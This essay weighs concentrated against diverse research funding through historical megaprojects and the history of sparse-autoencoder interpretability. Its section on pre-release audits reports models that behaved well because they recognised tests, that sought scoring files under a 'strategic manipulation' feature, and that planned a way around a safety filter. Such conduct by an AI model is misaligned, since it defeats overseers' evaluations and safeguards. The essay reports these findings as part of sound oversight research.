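The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 to simulate the entire human brain on a computer. The Federation of American Scientists puts its cost at €1 billion over ten years, which was roughly the announced budget. A 2023 report in *Nature* put the actual spending at about €600 million. The project contributed to neuroscience but did not produce the simulation.

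Less than a year after the Human Brain Project started, hundreds of neuroscientists called its approach too narrow in an open letter and threatened a boycott. The project changed its leadership and moved towards shared infrastructure, such as brain atlases and computing platforms. These tools outlasted the project's original agenda, which suggests that building them was the safer part of the plan.

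The Federation of American Scientists argues that a successful "moonshot" needs a clear goal and a clear route to it, and that the Human Brain Project had the goal. But the goal was less clear than this suggests, because nobody had agreed on what a simulated brain would have to do to count as correct. "Solve alignment" also lacks an agreed standard for success.

Japan's Fifth Generation project committed to a more specific approach. The Japanese government spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on it from 1982 to 1992 (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*), and a new central institute ran the work. The project's own statement, *Aim of the Project*, made logical inference the core of future computing and chose logic programming as the project's language. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer derives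 conclusions from them.

The institute built parallel computers for this purpose, but few people wanted them. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's information processing society, describes the result as the fastest of its kind in the world. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* report that the project had missed many of its goals and that the industry had moved in another direction. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The choice of technology had seemed wise in 1982, but the *Times* thought Japan's ability to stick to a plan had become a liability.

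The project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Its targets were also measurable, because engineers can count how many logical inferences a machine makes per second, but a measurable target is little help if it tracks the wrong thing. An alignment programme that committed to today's model architecture for ten years would run a similar risk.

### Reactors that got there first

A government can also lock in a technology without intending to. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Robin Cowan, 1990) treats them as an example of the lock-in that Arthur's model describes. The US Navy put a lot of work into developing the design for submarines, which need a compact reactor, so engineers already had years of experience with it when electricity companies began to buy reactors. By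 the time rival designs, such as those using heavy water or gas and graphite, were ready for the market, light water was too well established to displace.

Cowan reports that engineers considered light water inferior to some of its rivals. That is hard to prove, because the rivals never received as much development. Britain persisted with its own gas-cooled reactors and suffered long delays and large overruns, so the alternatives were not obviously better. Light-water reactors also work, and a country that adopted them gained from everybody else's experience. Lock-in on a decent design may do less harm than years of indecision. For alignment, the greater worry is that the Navy chose the reactor for a different purpose from the one it later served. AI companies similarly develop methods to make current products behave well, and the field may later depend on those methods for far more capable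 systems.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Opponents of concentration often cite Alzheimer's research, where no central body chose the agenda. In the early 1980s the field had dozens of unrelated theories and none dominated, according to *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2014). The amyloid hypothesis then gave the field a focus. It holds that the build-up of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid starts the disease, which implies that preventing or removing the build-up should help.

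There were good reasons to believe the amyloid hypothesis. As *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* explains, dozens of mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from cause severe Alzheimer's at an unusually young age, as do mutations in genes for the enzyme that cuts amyloid out of that protein. This is unusually direct evidence for a field's leading theory. John Hardy, who co-wrote the 1992 paper that made the hypothesis famous, later said he had meant it as "a framework for a research agenda". *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* quotes this remark and notes how thoroughly the 1992 paper came to dominate the field.

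Critics say that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis then crowded out researchers with other approaches. Rachael Neve, who helped discover one of the amyloid mutations, has said that an official at the US National Institutes of Health told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her grants. Dennis Selkoe, one of the hypothesis's best-known supporters, denies that anybody deliberately blocked other approaches. He attributes the agreement among researchers to strong evidence, but has also said that broader research would have left the field more advanced.

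Alzheimer's trials were fairly diverse by number, but the large, expensive ones were much more concentrated on amyloid. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, classified 497 trials that ended between 2010 and 2026, and 153 of them (31%) targeted amyloid. Amyloid was the target in 11 of the 12 trials Guth lists as the largest, ten of which stopped because the drugs weren't working.

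Guth blames institutions more than biology, and parts of that argument are weak. The list of 12 trials omits the main trial of lecanemab, an amyloid drug that slowed decline, even though that trial had about 1,800 participants. Guth also notes that researchers had published a rival theory before each of the 12 trials began, but this would be true in almost any field. One of the proposed causes is that American regulators accepted the removal of amyloid as grounds for early approval, but they first did so in 2021, after these trials had started. The more convincing evidence is that companies started large trials of a third and fourth drug of one type after the earlier drugs of that type had shown no benefit.

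The alternatives have done no better so far. Since 2022, drugs aimed at inflammation, metabolism and other targets have also failed, including semaglutide in trials with 3,808 people. Perhaps the disease is hard to treat, or patients receive treatment too late for any drug to help much. We can't tell from these failures what the alternatives would have achieved with 30 years of generous funding.

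Two amyloid antibodies have reached patients. *Machine Learning and Multimodal Biomarker Discovery in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) reports that patients on lecanemab declined about 27% less over 18 months than those on a placebo, and that donanemab slowed decline by about 35%. The absolute effects are small, averaging about half a point on an 18-point severity scale across the reviews collected in *Anti-Amyloid Antibodies in the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026).

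Researchers dispute whether patients would notice the difference. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (2026) pooled 17 trials with 20,342 people, called the effect on cognition and severity trivial, and recommended that future research turn to other mechanisms. Critics replied that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). An average that includes failed drugs will look worse than the results for the successful ones alone.

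Diranersen, which targets tau, the other main protein associated with the disease, may do better. In November 2026 researchers reported that patients on the drug had declined 38% less after 96 weeks than patients who started on a placebo. But Volpe (2026) notes in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that the trial missed its main goal, and that the result comes from a later stage in which everyone knew what they were taking.

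It seems that the amyloid researchers were partly right and that following them so closely held the field back by an unknown amount. Their hypothesis was supported by genetic evidence and led to the first drugs that slow the disease, though only slightly and after three decades. Strong evidence that amyloid was involved did not show that removing it would be enough. An alignment agenda could have the same problem if it correctly explained part of a model's behaviour but not the part that made the model dangerous.

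### The projects people remember

Famous projects are a biased sample, because people tend to cite the ones seen as successes. In 2013, Wellerstein found that someone called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for everything from cancer to nutritional supplements. Hardly anyone calls for a new War on Cancer, even though that programme produced treatments and a great deal of knowledge, because cancer still kills so many people.

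Supporters of energy research have often cited Apollo and the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan project, the Apollo program, and federal energy technology R&D programs* (Stine, 2009) compares these with the American energy programmes of the 1970s, which people generally consider less successful and few politicians cite as a model. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula note a shortage of academic studies of how and why government missions fail.

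Suppose, for illustration, that governments start 100 large projects and 20 succeed. If people remember 18 of the successes and 8 of the 80 failures, then 18 of the 26 projects they remember succeeded. Large projects would seem to succeed 69% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

The bias can also favour diversity. Critics of concentration cite Alzheimer's research because progress was slow, and rarely mention fields that agreed early on a good idea and pursued it. People also forget fields that had dozens of theories and made little progress, because histories of science are usually about discoveries.

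Apollo succeeded, but it may be the wrong comparison for alignment research. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that Apollo did something enormously expensive a few times and never had to do something useful cheaply and routinely. Alignment methods will have to work on every new model, at a price competing companies are willing to pay.

### What the successes had in common

The table compares the cases on two points. It omits light-water reactors, because nobody knows how good a fully developed rival would have been.

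| Case | Approaches pursued | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | One main method, then a private rival | Clear and agreed early | Reached its goal |
| Protein structure prediction | Many | Clear, repeated every two years | Solved for most single proteins |
| Manhattan Project | Several within one organisation | Clear, with decisive measurements along the way | Reached its goal |
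| Human Brain Project | One at first | None agreed | Missed its goal but left useful tools |
| Fifth Generation | One | Clear for speed, poor for usefulness | Missed many goals but trained engineers |
| Alzheimer's drugs | One in most of the largest trials | Clear but slow and expensive | Modest benefit after decades |

In the three successes, people could tell fairly soon whether an approach was working, using a test that measured something close to what they wanted. They also either had a method that already worked on a small scale, as with the genome, or pursued several until the evidence favoured one. When a test went badly, the Manhattan Project's managers moved people within weeks, while the Fifth Generation project kept to its plan and the drug companies kept returning to the same target. The concentration of funding predicts the results less well, since the genome project and the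 Fifth Generation project both backed one main approach but only the genome project succeeded.

Six cases can't establish this. A condition that held in three of the six by chance would have only a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three successes exactly. But history offers many conditions to consider, such as leadership, deadlines, secrecy, budgets or competition. With ten unrelated conditions like this, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 40%. The cases also differ in size, period and subject, and people who already knew the results used their judgement to choose the cases and fill in the table.

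## What shared tools and large teams built in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the best example in alignment research for supporters of concentration. From about 2022, several teams agreed on what was holding them back, adopted the same method to overcome it, and used far more computing power on it than most university groups could afford. They also gave away much of what they built, so we can ask which results needed many people to follow one agenda and which needed only shared tools.

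### More features than neurons

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers (activations) and passes them from layer to layer. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, and in image models some did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei recalls a "car detector" that combined its own visual signals with those of wheel detectors lower in the picture. When the same researchers turned to language models, they found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

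The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it, a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions are almost at right angles. The features then interfere a little, but this does limited harm if only a few are active at once. Most text isn't about bridges or tax law, so a model can let its features for those two topics overlap.

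Two neurons and three features are enough to illustrate this. Two neurons leave room for only two directions at right angles, so the network might space its three features evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so it looks meaningless on its own. If only B is active, with a strength of 2, the two neurons' values are (−1, 1.73), which neither A nor C alone could produce. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out and both values are zero, so the arrangement works only for features that rarely occur together.

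*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports similar behaviour in very small trained networks. It also notes that one real image model has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer, as the hypothesis predicts. According to the paper, superposition probably carries over to large models, but whether the exact geometry does is much less certain.

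### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations alone, without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation works like this:

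1. Encode. The SAE takes a list of activations x and computes f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where f lists the strengths of the candidate features. There are usually many more of these than there are numbers in x. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
2. Decode. It tries to rebuild the activations from the features, as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.
3. Score the result. The loss is L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, with λ setting how heavily.
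4. Adjust the weights to make the loss smaller, and repeat over billions of examples.

Suppose the activations are (−1, 1.73), as in the example with two neurons, and the SAE has already found the directions A, B and C. The table compares four ways the SAE could describe these activations when λ = 0.4.

| Strengths of A, B and C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
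| 1, 3, 1 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1.8, 0 | (−0.9, 1.56) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

Strengths of 1, 3, 1 and of 0, 2, 0 both rebuild the activations perfectly, and only the penalty leads the SAE to the simpler description, 0, 2, 0. But the penalty also falls as features get weaker, so the answer with the lowest loss of the four is slightly wrong, with every feature a bit weaker than it really is. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each input. A team at Google DeepMind kept a penalty but applied it to the number of active features, whatever their strength.

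Each feature is a direction that training produces without a label. To find out what a feature represents, people read the passages of text that activate it most, or have another AI model read them and write a label.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The method started outside large teams. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces it to decades of work on sparse coding, including studies of vision from the 1990s. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using SAEs to take features out of superposition. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team and a small collaboration outside the big companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published results on language models at about the same time. Anthropic's team decomposed a model with a single layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

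The companies then scaled up the method quickly. In May 2024 Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with SAEs of up to 34 million features. Researchers could also turn features up or down. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence that a feature matters than a list of passages that activate it. Weeks later Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text).

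Amodei wrote that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million of the 34 million were "alive", meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens. Amodei also guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 12 million would be about 1% of them or less.

The reconstructions lost information too. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the error seemed to level off above zero however large the SAE became, possibly because some of what goes on inside a model isn't made of sparse features.

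### The engineering

Anthropic wrote in a job advertisement that superposition had become "primarily an engineering challenge". If that was true, it supports the case for concentrating research, because engineering is predictable and divisible, and pooling did best for that kind of work in the arithmetic of research teams.

The SAE itself is simple. Anthropic's interpretability researchers thought its mathematics scaled well, according to a summary of their discussion by Strad, a recent graduate. They found the distributed computing around it hard, mostly because of the amount of data and the size of the SAEs.

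*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the data. The Google DeepMind team trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Recording activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 110 terabytes. The team wanted activations from several places in every layer, so the total came to about 22 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, a plausible cloud price, storage alone would cost roughly $450,000 a month.

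The team kept the activations on disk because it expected to train many SAEs on them with different settings, and generating them again would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for up to 100 days. Reading the data then became a bottleneck, since training a single SAE could require reading more than a gigabyte per second. The team built servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to several training jobs.

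The data also need shuffling. Activations from neighbouring words in a document are similar, so an SAE trained on them in order would keep adjusting to one document and then the next. Strad reports that as Anthropic's data grew to petabytes, shuffling slowed experiments more and more, until the team stopped to design a new method. Lieberum and colleagues settled for shuffling in batches of about a million activations. They guessed, but didn't test, that a perfect shuffle would hardly help, so some of the engineering may have been unnecessary.

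Very large SAEs don't fit on one chip. If a model's activations are a list of 10,000 numbers, an SAE with 16 million features needs 160 billion weights to encode and another 160 billion to decode. At two bytes each, the weights need 640 gigabytes, eight times the memory of a typical high-end chip of the time, and training needs several times more. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE 512 ways. Because they kept only the k strongest features overall, each part had to find its own strongest candidates and compare them with those from the other parts at every step. They report that a naive version could be ten times slower than theirs, and that two standard ways of dividing a neural network among chips didn't apply because an SAE has so few layers.

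A single SAE of moderate size required much less computing. For an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. But the main release contained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 including versions with different levels of sparsity, and required more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3. They wanted a complete set because following a computation through a model requires SAEs at every layer.

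The teams were smaller than you would expect from their computing bills. The OpenAI paper has nine authors, *Gemma Scope* has ten, and Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet has 22, including Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the outside group's paper a year earlier. Author lists leave out the many people who built the companies' computing clusters and general training software. Even so, these groups are closer in size to a university laboratory than to the Manhattan Project, though a university couldn't match the organisation around them.

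### Tools that small groups can use

Individuals started much of the shared software. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing the activations of open models, after he left Anthropic in 2022 and found the public tools frustrating. Joseph Bloom started SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, as an independent researcher. Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature and see which texts activate it. Google DeepMind now relies on both SAELens and Neuronpedia. The download page for its *Gemma Scope 2* has instructions for loading the SAEs with SAELens, and Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration.

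These tools make experiments easier to start, but they don't supply the computing power. Lieberum and colleagues write in *Gemma Scope* that they released their SAEs because the expense of training them had limited research outside industry. A student with one graphics card can download an SAE and study features that took a large company weeks of work. Google DeepMind says the work this release made possible includes research on hallucinations, secrets that a model knows and safer training.

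Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required about 110 petabytes of storage, around five times as much as the original Gemma Scope. It includes SAEs for the chat versions of the models, which makes it easier to study refusals and attempts to get around them.

Researchers also reuse SAEs from other companies. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding hidden behaviours in models, uses Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's explanations of their features. An automated investigator receives the features most active on 50 prompts, after another model has filtered out those that concern only grammar or low-level patterns. The researchers could concentrate on auditing because Goodfire had already trained and labelled the SAEs.

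A released SAE is useful only to groups that can run the model it was trained on. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed the open models studied in 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%, even though much better open models were available by then. This supports Greenspan's complaint that independent researchers mostly work on small, old models, and suggests that secrecy at the companies is only part of the reason.

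The remedy that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, mostly at Northeastern University in Boston, is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). It works together with a software library called NNsight, in four steps:

1. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code, such as "set these three neurons to 10 and record the output".
2. NNsight turns the code into a compact description of what to read and what to change.
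3. NDIF, which already has the model loaded, runs the description alongside other people's experiments on the same copy.
4. The researcher receives only the results they asked to save.

In their example, setting three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model makes it complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Running this on the shared service instead of a laptop takes one extra setting in the code. The same design works for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which most university groups could not load themselves. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service built on the same design, so a second region could copy the facility instead of designing one from scratch.

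NDIF is perhaps the closest thing alignment has to the shared facilities that Greenspan wants to model on CERN. Whoever runs the machines bears the costs, and users don't have to agree on which research is worthwhile. It can serve researchers who want to train SAEs, those who want to edit a model's stored facts, and those who see no value in either.

### Following a computation through a model

Features show what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. To trace those steps, researchers use transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activations it receives. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and draw the result as a graph.

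Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". So the model uses an intermediate step, Texas, that is in neither the question nor the answer. When he wrote, Anthropic had traced only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

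In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for circuit tracing, written by participants in its fellowship programme. Neuronpedia hosts an interface where people can make graphs without programming. Google DeepMind then released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). However, the versions that span all layers at once exist only for the two smallest models, and Google DeepMind suggests using narrower transcoders on big models because the compute needed for circuit work grows so fast. A small group can now trace circuits, but mostly in models far weaker than the ones people worry about.

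Goodfire's overnight interpretability run on a trillion-parameter model suggests that this gap is partly due to a lack of money and good engineering. But Goodfire has venture capital, and few academic groups could do a run like this.

### Looking inside models before their release

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its own models are probably the strongest results that small groups could not have produced. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in September 2025, describes one of the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so the researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well *because* it recognised the tests.

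Researchers compared the model with earlier versions from its own training and looked for features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. One responded to fake or suspicious content, and another to fiction. The researchers then suppressed such directions while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. Without suppression, the model commented on being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing most directions led it to misbehave in between zero and 5% of cases, though for some the figure was up to 8% or 9%.

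Any large disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features. The model never misbehaved as a result, which makes it more likely that recognising tests accounted for part of its good behaviour. This recognition may not explain all of the improvement over the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, because even the most effective suppression left the rate of misbehaviour slightly below Sonnet 4's normal rate of about 11%. On tests about financial crime, suppressing the directions didn't change the model's behaviour. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed recognition of tests with something like ethics.

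In 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, regularly measuring SAE features related to deception, cheating and similar concepts on samples of the model's work during training. When a feature was unusually active, another model sorted the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored. Anthropic sometimes changed the training after finding such problems, but it never trained the model directly on the features, since doing so might have taught the model to hide them.

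The features sometimes provided information that wasn't in the transcript. In one case, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and evasion became active, although nothing in the text was about concealment. But another tool, which describes activations in plain English, indicated that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

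Labels can also mislead about how a feature affects behavior. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for passwords less, because it stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model went about the task normally without ever considering a search. Someone who knew only the label would probably have predicted that amplifying the feature makes the model more dangerous.

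Nobody outside Anthropic could have done these audits at the time, because they required an unreleased model, earlier versions of it and records of its training. It is less clear that they required SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train. Four of the 14 directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment came from a method that takes much less compute, in which researchers subtract the activations for one short prompt ("the following is a real scenario") from those for another ("the following is a fictional scenario"). In longer automated tests, only two directions caused several kinds of bad behaviour when researchers suppressed them: the fiction direction and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The SAE's advantage was that it could find things the researchers had not thought to look for.

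Amodei set 2027 as the target for interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems". In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still unsure whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that ordinary tests of behaviour miss.

### What needed one agenda and what needed common tools

Agreement on an agenda seems to have sped up the work on SAEs. Because three companies were using nearly the same method, each could adopt the others' improvements. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. Gao and colleagues adopted Anthropic's definition of a dead feature, changed how training began, and added a term to the loss that revived dead features. Only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. The two SAEs differed in size and in the models they studied, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but this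 is the sort of cumulative progress that Kuhn expected from people who share a framework.

The companies remained competitors, so the example is better evidence for a common agenda than for a single organisation. It also doesn't show that most of the field had to join in, since three teams with a few dozen people between them were enough.

Many of the ideas that the large teams scaled up came from small groups. They did the early work on SAEs, and one group, Jacob Dunefsky and two colleagues, developed the transcoders that Google DeepMind and the circuit-tracing tools later used. Wu, Wang and Evans found a similar pattern across science, with small teams introducing ideas and larger ones developing them. Even while asking for more investment, Amodei wrote that many parts of interpretability need little computing. If the large teams had absorbed most small groups in 2022, they might have had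 fewer ideas to scale up.

Some of these tools depend more on a particular agenda than others. TransformerLens, NNsight and NDIF help anyone who wants to look inside a model, while a collection of SAEs is useful mainly to people who think sparse features are worth studying. When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, its interpretability team said it had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but was releasing the tools in the hope that others would find them useful. As a result, the best free tools for newcomers were built for an approach that one of its main developers was partly leaving. The team added that ARENA, a course that trains alignment researchers, would switch its teaching material to the new SAEs. The free tools and lessons made the method an easy choice for students, as in Arthur's account of lock-in.

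Audits inside the companies moved towards a mixture of methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features, directions for emotions and personality traits, and the tool that describes activations in English. Anthropic calls that tool non-mechanistic and warns that it may invent details. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that surveyed these techniques in 2026, reports that researchers had given up hope of a single technique that would do everything. One newer method, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, keeps the SAE's basic plan but replaces the list of features with words. One model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A large organisation with its own models can try such alternatives side by side, using much of the same infrastructure to collect activations for all of them.

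Large investments in interpretability came before common standards for judging the work. When Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs in 2024, they noted that researchers had no agreed way to tell a good SAE from a bad one. They measured how few features were active and how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, neither of which shows whether the features are useful for making a model safer. More than two years later, Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for judging claims in the field. Protein structure prediction, by contrast, had a shared test for 26 years before AlphaFold's success.

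## What happened when those methods were tested

Before 2025, most researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuilt a model's activations and whether people could understand the features. From January 2025, several groups compared the autoencoders with much simpler methods on tasks with known answers. The simpler methods usually did at least as well, and interpretability researchers still disagree about how much that matters.

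### Linear probes as the cheap alternative

The main rival was the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one property. They collect texts with and without the property, record the model's activations x for each, and look for weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. Here w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, so training a probe amounts to finding one useful direction in activation space.

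In the earlier example of a network with two neurons and three features, feature B has the direction (−0.5, 0.87). A probe for B could use that direction as its weights, with b = 0. If only B is active, with a strength of 2, then w·x is 2 and p is 88%. If only A or only C is active at the same strength, w·x is −1 and p is 27%. Labelled examples of B are enough to find these weights, whereas an SAE has to learn all three features. In a large model, a probe on a list of 10,000 activations needs about 10,000 weights, while an SAE with 16 million features needs 320 billion, although the SAE covers millions of possible concepts at once.

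A score means little without a simple baseline, such as a probe, to compare it with. An SAE feature that recognised 90% of harmful requests would sound useful, but it wouldn't be worth the extra compute if a probe recognised 95%.

Probes need labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. An SAE can reveal concepts nobody had thought of, as one did in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But most of the tests gave probes an advantage by using known concepts, because those are much easier to score.

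### An early complaint

Stephen Casper, a critic of how interpretability researchers evaluate their methods, had asked for such comparisons well before they appeared. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. That paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month, and Casper responded the same day in a blog post, *EIS XIII*. He admired the experiments but thought the paper fell short of his predictions, because Anthropic had still not shown that SAEs beat simpler baselines at anything an engineer would want to do. He did not consider SAE research misguided, and he pointed to other recent work in which SAEs had helped with a practical task.

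Casper also worried that Anthropic's approach might be better explained as "safety washing", meaning research that mainly makes a company look responsible, than as practical safety work. The later tests supported his technical complaint, but they can't show Anthropic's motives. Anthropic's use of SAE features in its own pre-release audits is some evidence against safety washing.

The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did include a baseline. They compared how well SAE features and the raw channels of the model's activations matched known concepts. Raw channels are an easier baseline to beat than a linear probe, which can combine all the channels.

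### Detecting and steering known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons. It used two Gemma 2 models with the SAEs Google DeepMind had released for them, and took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the feature labels on Neuronpedia. Most methods could learn from 144 passages per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test passages included misleading cases, such as a related word used in a different sense.

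The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For steering, they tried to make the model bring up the concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. An AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

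| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting an AI model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection seems to come from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training passages to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But an SAE used this way needs labelled examples too, and it did about as well as a program that counts words without using the model's internals. Linear probes were even worse than SAEs at steering, and both were far worse than simply telling the model what to write about.

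Steering with SAE features has since improved. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept only the best matches, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Their features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in the original test, but not as well as prompting.

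That is only a partial rebuttal, because it shows what well-chosen features can do, and the original test sampled concepts without selecting for promising ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their results with LoRA's old score. Prompting did better with their simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. They think SAEs are more useful for research than in products, because steering with features does "controlled damage" to a model.

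In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported on a task closer to safety. They tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those in the training data. A detector needs to handle unfamiliar prompts because people who want to misuse a model keep finding new ways to ask. There was some reason to expect SAEs to help, since a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

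The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team called cheap and very good. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. One critic objected that such experiments test a guess about which classifiers generalise, and that there was little reason to expect any kind of interpretability to help with this. If the critic is right, the result reflects the choice of task more than the quality of SAEs, but the team had chosen the task as a fair example of what it hoped to use SAEs for.

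In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs could be useful even if they usually did worse than standard methods. They could be if they did better on some datasets and researchers could tell when to use them. SAEs did do better on some datasets, but the team couldn't find a way of combining them with standard methods that consistently beat a combination of standard methods alone. SAEs also looked promising for spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality datasets, but the team then got similar results with simple baselines.

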